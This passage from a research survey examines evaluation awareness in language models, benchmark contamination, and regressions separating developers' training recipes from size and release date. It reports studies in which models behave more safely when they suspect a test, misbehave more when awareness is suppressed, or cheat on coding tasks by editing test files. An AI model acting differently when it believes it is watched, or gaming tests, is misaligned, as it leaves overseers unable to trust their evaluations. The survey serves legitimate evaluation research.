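Recognising a test can also move models' results in opposite directions. The draft report *Verbalized vs Behavioral Eval-Awareness in Frontier and Frontier-Adjacent Reasoning Models* (Jonnalagadda, 2026) added a note to the system prompt announcing an evaluation, a review by safety researchers and a comparison with the model's behaviour in deployment. On prompts from alignment tests, the refusal rate rose by 5.4 percentage points for Qwen3-235B and fell by 6.7 for Claude Opus 4.7, while four other models showed no clear change. The note alone therefore shifted the gap between Alibaba's model and Anthropic's by about 12 percentage points.

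Models also differ in how often they mention being tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, gave six open models the same 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark. The share of outputs with any sign of stated awareness ranged from 0.17% for Nvidia's Nemotron 49B to 6.1% for OLMo 3 32B.

### The Goodfire and AISI study

The interpretability company Goodfire and AISI investigated whether models behave more safely when they mention that they might be being tested. In *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety* (2026), Aranguri and Bloom ran open-weight reasoning models, including OLMo 3, OLMo 3.1 and Kimi K2.5, on about 19 safety benchmarks. These contain harmful requests, jailbreaks and tasks that try to misuse agents. Another language model read each run's written reasoning and flagged the run if it could quote a passage where the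 tested model explicitly considered that it might be under evaluation.

*Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3*, a follow-up that uses the same judge, reports that models voiced awareness of being tested in about 3–6% of runs. They refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often in these runs than in the others. Newer models voiced awareness more often than older ones.

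These figures limit how far stated awareness can distort an average score. Even if awareness caused the whole difference, 18 points more refusal in 6% of runs would raise a model's overall refusal rate by only 0.06 × 18, or about 1.1 points. So a 20-point gap between two companies' models would need another explanation, unless awareness is much more common in one of them or mostly goes unstated. Stated awareness can be more common than 6%. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 reasoned explicitly about being in an alignment test in up to 26.8% of samples, depending on the group of tests.

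### Comparing answers to the same prompt

Runs that voice awareness can refuse more often even if awareness has no effect at all. Take a crude request for a bomb recipe and a chemistry question with a plausible purpose, and run a model 100 times on each. Suppose the crude request looks more like a test and also draws more refusals:

| Prompt | Runs voicing awareness | Refusals among them | Other runs | Refusals among them |
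|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb recipe | 40 | 36 (90%) | 60 | 54 (90%) |
| Chemistry question | 10 | 3 (30%) | 90 | 27 (30%) |
| Both together | 50 | 39 (78%) | 150 | 81 (54%) |

On each prompt, the model refuses equally often whether or not it voices awareness of being tested. The prompt confounds the pooled comparison, which shows a 24-point gap in refusal rates because most of the runs in which the model voices awareness come from the prompt it usually refuses anyway.

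Comparing runs on the same prompt and then averaging the differences over prompts fixes this, giving the correct answer of zero here. *Tracing eval awareness emergence* did this for OLMo on Fortress, a benchmark about risks to national security and public safety, using only the questions that produced both kinds of run. The gap varied widely between checkpoints.

Same-prompt comparison drops every prompt on which all runs or no runs voice awareness of being tested. It also cannot rule out that something within a run causes both the remark and the refusal. For example, if the model's reasoning in one run happens to focus on how dangerous the request is, that focus may lead to both.

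Suspicion of being tested can also be present in runs that don't voice it. Aranguri, in *Logits as a new monitor for evaluation awareness*, calculated how likely Kimi K2.5 was to write "The user might be testing" at each sentence break in its reasoning. Whether a run voiced suspicion explained only 0.4% of the variance in this measure, but whether the prompt ever produced such a run explained 24.9%. So runs on the same prompt seem to have about as much suspicion whether or not they voice it. Comparing the two groups can show the effect of voicing suspicion, but it largely misses the effect of having it.

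### Does awareness change behaviour?

Researchers can test directly whether a model's remarks about being tested affect its behaviour by adding them to its reasoning or cutting them out. According to Aranguri, the study with Bloom showed that such remarks cause Kimi K2.5 to refuse more on Fortress. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) edited the reasoning of eight open-weight models on four benchmarks and found much smaller effects. Jonnalagadda reports that adding the remarks had an effect size of at most 0.06 and removing them at most 0.12, on a scale where 0.1 conventionally counts as small. Runs in which the model mentioned being tested unprompted differed from other runs by at most 3.7 percentage points.

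Jonnalagadda's experiment shows how small samples can mislead. In 63 cases where the note in the system prompt led Qwen3 to voice awareness of being tested, doing so seemed to add 22 points to the effect on refusals. A preregistered repeat with 100 cases on new prompts gave −1.7 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Other evidence suggests that the effect can occur without the remark. Examples include Deckenbach and colleagues' result and Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are described in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, from the research organisation FAR.AI. When Anthropic weakened internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. This is causal evidence from a closed model, but weakening a feature may change several things at once.

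Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, found that problem in the open model QwQ-32B. When they suppressed the neurons most associated with its remarks about being tested, refusals fell along with the remarks. The loss of the remarks explained only 4–10% of the fall in refusals, with an uncertainty interval that includes zero. About half occurred because the same neurons also promote refusal directly. The rest could come from unspoken awareness or other internal changes.

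Part of the conflict arises because researchers use "evaluation awareness" to mean different things. They measure it by asking the model, by looking for remarks in its reasoning, or by reading its internal activity, and these methods often give different results. Donnelly and colleagues cite AISI's tests of two Claude models. When AISI asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned a test in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5, so awareness would appear to have fallen if measured by remarks alone.

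Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, compared six measures related to awareness across up to 37 open models and found that only one of the 15 pairwise correlations was significant. Heidari and colleagues compared internal and stated awareness prompt by prompt, and the correlation was below 0.19 in all six of their models. Studies may also disagree about the role of size because they measure awareness differently. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, report that internal awareness grows steadily with size across 15 models. Nayan and colleagues, who asked models to classify transcripts, found that training a model to follow instructions mattered more than size.

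So Knecht and colleagues can be right that a remark in the reasoning hardly matters, while Deckenbach and colleagues are right that knowledge of tests makes models score as safer. The Kimi K2.5 result is harder to reconcile with Knecht and colleagues', because both concern sentences in the reasoning. The results may differ because the sentences mean different things. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separated remarks that the user is testing the model's ability from remarks that the user is testing its boundaries. In Qwen3-32B on Fortress, runs with the first kind of remark complied 24 to 46 points more often. A study that mixes the two kinds could find an effect in either direction or none, depending on the proportions. The Kimi K2.5 result also comes from one model on one benchmark, and that model may react more strongly than most.

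Broader evidence suggests that the form of a prompt affects whether models refuse. Jonnalagadda found that six models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, refused 7.5 to 13 points more often on prompts labelled as evaluations than on prompts labelled as deployment. But the two sets of prompts differ in topic and in how much dangerous content they contain, so the gap may not come from models recognising a test. Nayan and colleagues kept the harmful request fixed and changed only the framing. Telling models that a grader would assess the answer lowered average compliance by 4.8 points, and telling them that the situation was real lowered it by 5.8 points. If models refused harmful requests only because they believed they were being tested, telling them that the situation was real should have raised compliance.

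### What the available checks miss

A new private test keeps its questions out of training data. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) compared 20 models from ten providers using questions about annual reports. The questions stayed off the public web until the benchmark's release. The paper also compared models with different training cut-offs to look for remaining leaks. This protection is temporary because a published benchmark can enter training data within months.

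Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) argue in *Benchmark Contamination* that holding a test back closes only one of five routes by which answers can reach a model. The training data may still contain the documents behind the questions, later events that reveal the answers, or many problems built on the same pattern. An agent may also find the answers during the run, for instance on the web or in a project's version history. A model can also recognise a private test, as GPT-5.2 did with OpenAI's private benchmarks.

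Rewriting test items can expose memorisation. MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 known programming tasks. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the originals to 62.5% on the new versions, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Kimi's lead shrank from 8.0 points to 5.5, so here the familiar tasks inflated the gap but did not change which model led. Some of the drop may only reflect harder tasks. Rewriting can also affect models' scores unequally for reasons unrelated to memorisation. When Nayan and colleagues paraphrased questions about whether a model was under oversight, accuracy dropped significantly in 13 of 36 models and rose in some others. Models may also still recognise a rewritten question as a test.

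The most direct remedy for recognition is to use prompts from real conversations. Williams and colleagues took conversations that users had held with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. All three of their measures of awareness then stayed within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real traffic. Only developers have recent private conversations, but the researchers also tried WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. With it, they correctly predicted in 63.9% of comparisons which of two GPT-5 models would misbehave more, where guessing would give 50%.

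Running the same WildChat prompts on models from several companies is a promising way to compare developers, because anyone can do it. But Williams and colleagues have checked the method's predictions only against OpenAI's traffic so far, and prompts written for ChatGPT may represent other companies' users less well. The method also misses rare failures, since one that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of 1 million. Tool use is hard to reproduce because the files and websites involved have changed since the original conversation. For example, GPT-5.4 sometimes used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. This was 21 times as common after release as the simulation had predicted, mostly because the simulated environment differed from the real one.

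Testers can also treat models' remarks about being tested as a warning sign. Anthropic revised the scenarios in its auditing tool Petri by hand until models voiced suspicion less often. Testers can instead remove the runs that contain such remarks and check whether a result changes. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) tried this on the gap between how openly models acknowledge hints from users and hints from tools in their reasoning. The gap remained, and in some models it widened slightly. Neither approach catches models that recognise a test but don't say so, and Anthropic's could make the problem harder to notice by selecting scenarios in which this happens.

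When a developer publishes its training data, researchers can search it for test items and for text about tests. *Tracing eval awareness emergence* examined answers to 6,735 safety prompts in OLMo's fine-tuning data and found that 21% of the answers written by the teacher model DeepSeek-R1 expressed awareness of being tested. This suggests a source for this habit in OLMo that testing the finished model could not have revealed. But searches for matching strings of words miss paraphrases and translations. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which a 13-billion-parameter model matched GPT-4 on benchmarks after training on rephrased test items that a string-matching filter did not catch. Even OLMo's published data omits the answers the model wrote during reinforcement learning. Outsiders cannot search the training data of the largest closed models at all.

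## Can statistics over many released models separate recipe from scale and date?

Even on a clean test with identical settings, two released models usually differ in size and age as well as in how their developers trained them. To separate these factors without retraining anything, researchers can look for patterns across many released models, which König and colleagues call the observational approach. Each model is one data point, with known features such as parameter count, release date and developer as the inputs and its measured behaviour as the outcome. The method uses training runs that others have already paid for, and it can include models far too large for an academic experiment.

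A simple regression of this kind, for model *i*, is

*y*ᵢ = β₀ + β₁ log *S*ᵢ + β₂ *t*ᵢ + *u*_d(i) + εᵢ.

Here *y* is the rate of some behaviour, *S* is the number of parameters, *t* is the release date and *d*(*i*) is the developer of model *i*. β₁ is the change in the rate when size grows by a fixed factor, and β₂ is the change per year at a fixed size. *u* is how far a developer's models lie above or below the rate predicted from their size and date, and ε is the remaining difference for the individual model.

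Researchers often treat *u* as a random intercept, assuming that the developers' shifts come from a bell curve centred on zero and estimating its width. A developer with 20 models then gets a shift close to its own average, while the shift for a developer with two models is pulled towards zero because two models are weak evidence. If the estimated width is zero, knowing the developer adds nothing to knowing size and date. Regressions that combine ordinary coefficients with random intercepts are called mixed-effects models. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a study of multilingual tests, adds slopes to the intercepts by estimating a separate size effect for each model family.

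Because the recipe includes size, the task is to separate size from the rest of it.

### An invented example

Suppose Lab A's large model misbehaves in 30% of runs and Lab B's small model in 12%. The 18-point gap could come entirely from size, entirely from the rest of the recipe, or from two effects that partly cancel, and no calculation based on these two models alone can distinguish these possibilities.

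Lab A then releases a small model, trained the same way as its large one, that misbehaves in 10% of runs. At Lab A, size adds 20 points. Lab B's small model is 2 points worse than Lab A's. So the 18-point gap seems to consist of 20 points for size, minus 2 points for Lab A's slightly better recipe. But this split is valid only if size would also add 20 points at Lab B, which means a large model from Lab B would misbehave in 32% of runs.

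Now suppose Lab B does release a large model, and it misbehaves in only 15% of runs:

| | Small model | Large model | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 10% | 30% | +20 points |
| Lab B | 12% | 15% | +3 points |
| A minus B | −2 points | +15 points | |

The effect of size now depends on the recipe, and vice versa. Lab A's recipe is slightly better for small models and twice as bad for large ones, perhaps because its training tasks contain loopholes that only a large model can find. A regression that assumes additive effects would give the averages, 11.5 points for size and 6.5 points for coming from Lab A, but neither matches the difference between any two of these models. Researchers can add a term that lets the size effect differ between labs, but with only four models the regression then fits the data perfectly, so they can't estimate the random error.

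Whether effects add up also depends on the scale of measurement. Many studies use log-odds instead of percentages, which keeps predictions between 0% and 100%. On that scale, the prediction for Lab B's large model based on the first three models would be about 34% instead of 32%.

### Size and date in a test of robot attendants

In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) used a mixed-effects model to study a behaviour that developers try to train away. They had 72 language models plan the actions of a simulated robot in a hospital room and gave each model 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm or giving a patient medication labelled for someone else. They used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each response violated the American Medical Association's ethical principles.

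The average violation rate was 13.5% for Claude models, 28.0% for Gemini, 36.9% for GPT, 63.4% for Qwen, 64.4% for Gemma and 80.7% for Llama. The mixed-effects regression covered only 45 open-weight models from four families, because companies do not publish the sizes of their proprietary models. A model one standard deviation larger than average (on a logarithmic scale) had a violation rate 10.5 points lower, and one released a standard deviation later had a rate 13.0 points lower. With size and release date in the regression, the estimated variance between families was practically zero. Nakao and Takemoto conclude that the open-weight families differ mostly because some contain larger and newer models, but they call this suggestive, since four families are very few for estimating a variance.

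This result is compatible with a large recipe effect, because a release date does nothing to a model by itself. Newer models behave differently because their developers used different data, post-training or safety tests, and Nakao and Takemoto interpret the date effect as a sign of better alignment methods. The family term captures only differences between developers that persist over time. If all four developers had improved their refusal training at the same pace, the regression would show a strong effect of date and no effect of family, even though changes in the recipe had caused the whole change in behavior.

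Considerable variation also remains within families. The residual variance is 0.022, so a model's actual rate differs from the rate predicted by its size and date with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. Some of that is probably due to recipe. The study includes 14 models that various groups had fine-tuned for medicine, each paired with a general-purpose counterpart. Half of them violated the principles less often than their counterparts, and the average difference was small and not statistically significant. But the UltraMedical models were consistently safer, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. Further training seems to have lowered the violation rate in some models and raised it in others. A family term cannot show this, because the regression puts the medical models in the same families as the models they came from.

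The mixed-effects model also leaves out the proprietary families, so it can't be used to explain why Claude's average is 23 points below GPT's. Age accounts for some of that gap, since the GPT group includes the old GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose rate is 93.3%.

### When a regression can show cause and effect

Release date is a confounder for almost any training method that spread over time. Suppose a new method has no effect on misbehaviour, but the rate fell for other reasons from 40% in models from 2024 to 20% in models from 2026. Two of ten models used the method in 2024, and eight of ten did in 2026. Models with the method then misbehave in 24% of runs on average and models without it in 36%, so the method appears to remove a third of the misbehaviour. Comparing models within each year correctly shows no effect.

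König and colleagues set out the conditions under which such comparisons have a causal meaning. One is exchangeability. For every training choice *a*, the outcome *Y*(*a*) that a model would have had under *a* must be independent of *A*, the choice its developer actually made. This means the models trained with the method must not differ systematically from the others in anything else that affects the behaviour. The comparison within years only needs this to hold among models from the same year.

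Data on released models cannot show whether exchangeability holds. If the developers who adopted the method also hired more safety testers, and nobody recorded this, researchers would attribute the testers' effect to the method. According to König and colleagues, researchers can assess the assumption only with experiments or with prior knowledge of how the models were made. They found that researchers rarely use the statistical techniques that could relax it, perhaps because adjusting for a confounder requires measuring it. Companies keep the parameter counts of proprietary models secret, and even developers who publish a model's weights often withhold its data mix.

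The other main condition is overlap, which statisticians call positivity. Every training choice of interest must occur in the data, and if researchers compare models within groups, each choice must occur in every group. If no model used the new method in 2024 and every model used it in 2026, researchers could not compare models with and without it within either year.

The robot study has a similar gap. Its Llama models from Meta, versions 3 to 3.2, came out in 2024, while Google's Gemma 3 and 4 came out in 2025 or later. A regression can compare the two families only by assuming that they follow the same trend over time. It estimates much of that trend from other families, such as Qwen, which have both older and newer models. If Llama would have improved more slowly than Qwen, the estimated difference between Llama and Gemma is wrong.

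There is a tradeoff between exchangeability and overlap. As researchers hold more features constant, the remaining models are more plausibly comparable, but there are fewer of them. A comparison restricted to open-weight models of about 30 billion parameters released in the same quarter might include two or three.

Developers choose which models to release, which can also bias the comparison. König and colleagues cite evidence that some laboratories privately test many variants of a model on a benchmark and publish only the best score. If a company trains ten variants and releases the one that cheats least, its recipe will look better than it typically is. A causal reading also requires that one model's training does not affect another model's outcome. This assumption fails when one company uses another's model as a teacher for its own.

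### Do the effects of size and date hold up elsewhere?

An earlier study, *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026), used a similar regression and found no effect of date. It measured how far the choices of 75 model configurations differed from those of human participants in dilemmas about self-driving cars, such as whether to spare the young or the old. A model with ten times as many parameters was about 21% closer to human preferences. Adding release date to the regression did not improve it (*p* = 0.76).

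The two results may differ because of the models studied. In the dilemma study, 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, and Takemoto warns that such a short period could hide gradual improvement. The results may also differ because developers have good reason to train models to refuse harmful instructions and less reason to train them on whom a car should hit, so later recipes might change refusals but leave dilemma choices alone. Takemoto's family variable would reveal little about the leading companies anyway, because it has separate categories for DeepSeek, Llama, Gemma and Qwen but groups all other models, including GPT and Claude, under "Other".

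Comparing different sizes within one family avoids some of these difficulties, because the models usually share a developer, a generation and much of their training. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison using scenarios in which a government restricts a right, for example by tracking people in emergency shelters. It covers Qwen 3 (8 to 235 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (4 to 27 billion) and Mistral (12 to 123 billion). Endorsement of the restrictions did not rise or fall systematically with size in any of these families. Samway and colleagues therefore suspect that the patterns they found come from training data or alignment procedures.

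With only three or four sizes per family, a moderate trend could easily be missed, so finding no trend is weak evidence. When instructed by system prompt to defend government authority, Gemma 3 27B went from rejecting most restrictions to endorsing nearly all of them, the largest shift of any model in the main comparison. The smaller Gemma 3 models were also highly steerable. This is stronger evidence, and it suggests that steerability is a trait of the family rather than of a particular size, although three models with largely the same training are close to a single observation of Google's recipe.

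Researchers can also choose the same kinds of model from every family, so that a difference between families cannot be mistaken for an effect of size. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) took a large model, a small model of the same generation and an older model from each of four families (GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama). They tested the models with questions that psychologists use to reveal human biases. On questions about beliefs, such as judging probabilities, larger and newer models were more rational: Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash five and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro two. On questions about preferences, such as attitudes to risk, larger and newer models more often gave the irrational answers that most people give. So size can reduce one bias and strengthen another in the same families, and a size effect measured for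 one behaviour is weak evidence about another. The comparison of old and new models still combines everything that each company changed between generations.

### Is the developer a good stand-in for the recipe?

Most of these regressions represent the recipe by the name of a developer or a family. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) shows how much that can miss, although it studied ability, not unwanted behaviour. The researchers used training compute, release period and developer to explain the scores of 809 models, released between late 2022 and early 2025, on a knowledge and reasoning benchmark. Large models tend to come from particular developers, so some of the variation in scores could be due to either compute or developer. The researchers divided this shared variation with a Shapley decomposition, which averages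 each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors can be added to the regression.

Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation in scores and the developer about 14%. Nearly half was left over as differences between individual models. Among the major developers alone, compute explained 45%, so these percentages depend on which models the researchers include. The leftover differences were large even for models from the same company. After adjusting for compute and release period, Mertens and colleagues found that a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th.

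If recipes for ability vary this much within companies, recipes that affect behaviour may too, as the wide gap between Google's two models on Gray Swan's cheating test suggests. A random intercept for Google would average over such models. A small developer effect would then mean that a company's models share no consistent tendency, but particular training choices could still matter.

### How many independent observations are 241 models?

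Of these comparisons, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) covers the most developers. Kauk asked 241 models from 33 developers how likely it is that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. When 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question in 2023, the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%.

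Kauk fitted a mixed-effects model with random intercepts for developers and for individual models. Since most companies keep model size secret, Kauk used price as a proxy for capability. More expensive models gave higher estimates, rising for a typical model from 7.0% at $0.03 per million input tokens to 13.2% at $16. Release date had no clear effect on the estimate, but estimates varied less among newer models. The standard deviation was 5.5 percentage points for models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 points for those released later.

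The 241 judgements behind this agreement are not independent. Kauk warns that the answers probably reflect training data, including published polls of experts, and developers' alignment choices. In 18% of the answers, the model's explanation referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Newer models may agree more closely because they share more of this text or because alignment methods have become more alike.

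Statisticians express the loss of information from such dependence as an effective sample size. If *n* observations fall into groups of average size *m*, it is

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

The correlation ρ is the share of total variance that lies between groups, as *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains. If ρ is 0, models from one developer are no more alike than models from different developers, and if it is 1, all of a developer's models give the same answer. Kauk's 33 developers have about 7.3 models each. With a correlation of 0.5, the denominator is 1 + 6.3 × 0.5, or about 4.15, so the 241 models carry as much information about the average answer as 58 independent ones. A confidence interval for that average should be about twice as wide as one calculated as if all 241 models were independent.

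The value of 0.5 is illustrative. With 0.1, the effective number would be about 148, and with 1, it would be 33, the number of developers. The formula is an approximation, as *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out, and it applies to an overall average. For a comparison between kinds of developer, the number of developers matters more than the number of models. Kauk's finding that Chinese models gave somewhat higher estimates than American ones is based on 13 Chinese and 17 American developers, however many models each has released. Comparing one developer's cheap and expensive models can be more precise than the formula implies, because whatever the models have in common cancels out.

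Even 58 may be too high, because the calculation treats the 33 developers as independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and found an average correlation of 0.39 between two models' errors. With all nine models treated as one group, the same formula gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent models. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise the figure above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. Question difficulty, as measured by disagreement among human annotators, explained little of the shared error. Common ancestry is one possible reason for the rest.

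Kohli could measure this correlation because the models answered many questions. Kauk's models answered only one, so a cause that shifts every developer's answer by the same amount can't be detected. In the regression, the shift becomes part of β₀, the baseline for all models, and leaves the price coefficient and the developers' intercepts unchanged. If published polls had pulled every model's estimate towards 10%, the data would look the same as if each model had arrived at 10% independently. Kauk suggests training a model without the published estimates and asking it the same question, which could distinguish these two explanations.

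## What do different developers' models have in common?

The correlated errors that Kohli found among nine models also occur in much larger collections. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 349 open models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and 71 models, many of them proprietary, on 14,042. For each pair, they looked only at questions both models got wrong, because two accurate models will agree on most right answers whatever their origins. Among the 349 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among the 71 models, the figures were 60% and 33%.

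Random picking is an easy baseline to exceed, because people and models both choose some wrong answers more often than others. The differences between pairs of models are more informative. Among the 349 open models, coming from the same company added 6.6 percentage points to a pair's agreement on errors, and having the same architecture added 7.6. Among the 71 models, a shared company added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered more. According to the regression, two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on their errors 13.5 points more often than two models of average accuracy.

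Better models might share more errors because they share more data or methods, but faulty answer keys could produce the same pattern. Suppose a test's answer key is wrong on 4% of questions. Every model that answers those questions correctly and scores 95% will be marked wrong on all of them, and they will make up four-fifths of its recorded errors.

Some pairs of models are too similar for that explanation. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no public statement linking the two. An unannounced connection seems more likely than coincidence, though a mix-up in the leaderboard's data could produce the same result.

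Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that errors become more alike as models improve. They measured similarity as

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp),

where c_obs is the probability that two models choose the same option and c_exp is that probability for two unrelated models with the same accuracies. If two models are each right on 90% of questions with ten options, c_exp is 0.9² + 0.1²/9, or about 0.81. If they actually agree on 87%, κ is about 0.31.

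Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group from other developers. κ rose with accuracy on both benchmarks they used. This method excludes pairs in which a company built one model from another of its own, but not pairs in which one model learned from a rival's outputs.

The similarity also affects testing. Nine models acting as judges gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own (an average correlation of 0.84), and the link remained after adjusting for accuracy. So a judge from a third company may favor whichever of two models makes errors more like its own.

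### Similar answers to open questions

Requests with no right answer avoid the problem of faulty answer keys. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 such requests, 50 times each. They turned each answer into a vector, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured how similar the vectors were on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction. For the 25 models they describe in detail, the average similarity between two models' answers to the same request ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.81, and their answers to a request for a product description shared phrases such as "Elevate your iPhone with our".

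Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that any two answers to the same request will look similar on this scale. They collected pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, and 20–32% of these still passed 0.8, the threshold for convergence. The pairs in Jiang and colleagues' data passed it two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. Neither study asked people the same questions. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett that did so on creative tasks and found the models' answers much more alike than people's.

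Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for a metaphor about time. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers. People have compared time to a river for centuries, so the models could have learned the image from the same books and web pages. They could also have learned it from one another, or each company's training could have favoured safe, familiar images.

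### Inheritance, borrowing and convergence

Models from different developers may share a trait because they started from the same base weights or trained on the same web text, because they trained on a teacher model's outputs, or because similar training pressures produced the trait in each independently.

The histories predict different results when a researcher changes one ingredient at a time. Suppose four students start from the same base model. Two learn from a teacher that cheats on programming tasks and two from an honest teacher. Each then goes through reinforcement learning on tasks where the test file is either editable or locked. If only one history were at work, the students' cheating rates might be:

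| Student's training | Inherited from the base | Borrowed from the teacher | Caused by the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating teacher, editable tests | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Cheating teacher, locked tests | 30% | 30% | 2% |
| Honest teacher, editable tests | 30% | 2% | 30% |
| Honest teacher, locked tests | 30% | 2% | 2% |

Whether a student shows a trait depends on its teacher if the trait is borrowed and on its task if the trait is convergent. An inherited trait appears in all four students, and changing it would require a different base model. Real results may well combine these causes. For example, a student might learn a trick from a teacher that cheats, and training with editable tests might then reinforce it.

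When nobody can run the experiment, incidental details help show whether one model learned a habit from another or both developed it independently. A student model that learned the habit from a teacher model should also have picked up some of the teacher's pointless quirks, such as favourite phrases, and it can't have had the habit before the teacher existed. Models that developed the habit independently need to share only what training rewards. For example, two agents might both learn to pass tests without doing the work, one by editing the test file and the other by writing the expected outputs into its program.

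### How common is each shared cause?

Web text is probably the most widespread shared cause, because nearly every developer pretrains on it. The OPT and Pythia models and one of the Falcon models each learned from a different version of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, yet Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) found in *PhyloLM* that these models continue text in similar ways. The paper gives the archive as the likely reason. The web also contains accounts of how earlier models behaved, including conversations that users have made public and news stories about safety tests. A new model can learn from these how an AI assistant typically acts. Published polls about extinction risk may similarly have made the answers of Kauk's models more alike.

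Open models often share base weights. Yax and colleagues note that a few hundred new language models appear on the sharing site Hugging Face every day, and that most of them inherit weights or data from existing models. For example, OpenChat 3.5 and Zephyr 7B Alpha are both derived from Mistral 7B. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google pretrain their own base models, so shared weights are unlikely to explain a fault that all three companies' models have.

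Evidence about teacher models comes mostly from open projects that name their teachers, such as OLMo 3, and from press reports, such as the one about Chinese companies and Gemini 4. Jiang and colleagues suggest that text written by other models could explain why models from different companies give similar answers, but they did not test this. Developers can also train on another model's text by accident, when users post chatbot conversations online and a web crawl later collects them.

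Two developers may share a teacher model without knowing it, because they downloaded the same public post-training data. Open projects document which example answers and preference pairs they use, but closed companies rarely do, so outsiders cannot tell how often the leading models share such data. Goel and colleagues found that models become more similar as their accuracy rises, and that this trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. The stronger trend is equally consistent with shared post-training data and shared post-training methods.

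Developers' training methods are similar at least in outline, since all major general-purpose models had gone through reinforcement learning for reasoning by October 2025. Companies publish too little to show how similar the details are. Architecture may matter less than expected. In a preliminary analysis, Goel and colleagues found that switching to the Mamba architecture may not be enough to make a model's errors more distinctive.

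Several developers may also buy training environments (simulated workplaces where agents practise tasks) from the same supplier, and so share the loopholes in those environments. It is unclear how common this is, because developers seldom disclose where their tasks come from.

Almost all the leading developers have commercial goals, and they compete for the same users and leaderboard positions. These shared goals could make their models more alike even if the developers shared no data or suppliers. Commercial goals are also the hardest shared cause to test with released models, because hardly any leading models come from developers without such goals.

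### Galton's problem

Linguists have a similar difficulty when testing whether two features of languages tend to occur together. Related languages inherit features and neighbouring languages borrow them, so a hundred languages may reflect only a few independent events. Researchers call this Galton's problem. Jäger (2026), in *Computational Typology*, shows how much a result can change when the analysis accounts for it.

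Languages with more speakers tend to have more distinct speech sounds. Treating 1,182 languages as independent, Jäger found a correlation of 0.39, with a 95% credible interval of 0.34 to 0.44. Jäger then used a phylogenetic comparative method, which places the languages on a family tree and models how their features change along its branches. In this model, each feature drifts at random but tends to return to a long-run average. The expected covariance between languages *i* and *j* is

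(σ² / 2λ) e^(−λ*t*ᵢⱼ),

where *t*ᵢⱼ is the length of the path between them through the tree, σ is the size of the random changes and λ is the strength of the pull back to the average. Two languages that separated recently therefore count as little more than one observation.

The method compares changes instead of present-day values, testing whether branches that gained speakers also tended to gain sounds. The correlation between the changes was −0.04, with an interval that includes zero. The original correlation came from differences between whole families, which Jäger attributes to geography and historical accident. By contrast, the same method still found a tendency for languages with prefixes to have prepositions. Across 422 languages, that correlation was 0.79 when the languages were treated as independent and 0.35 between changes along the branches, with an interval of 0.07 to 0.62.

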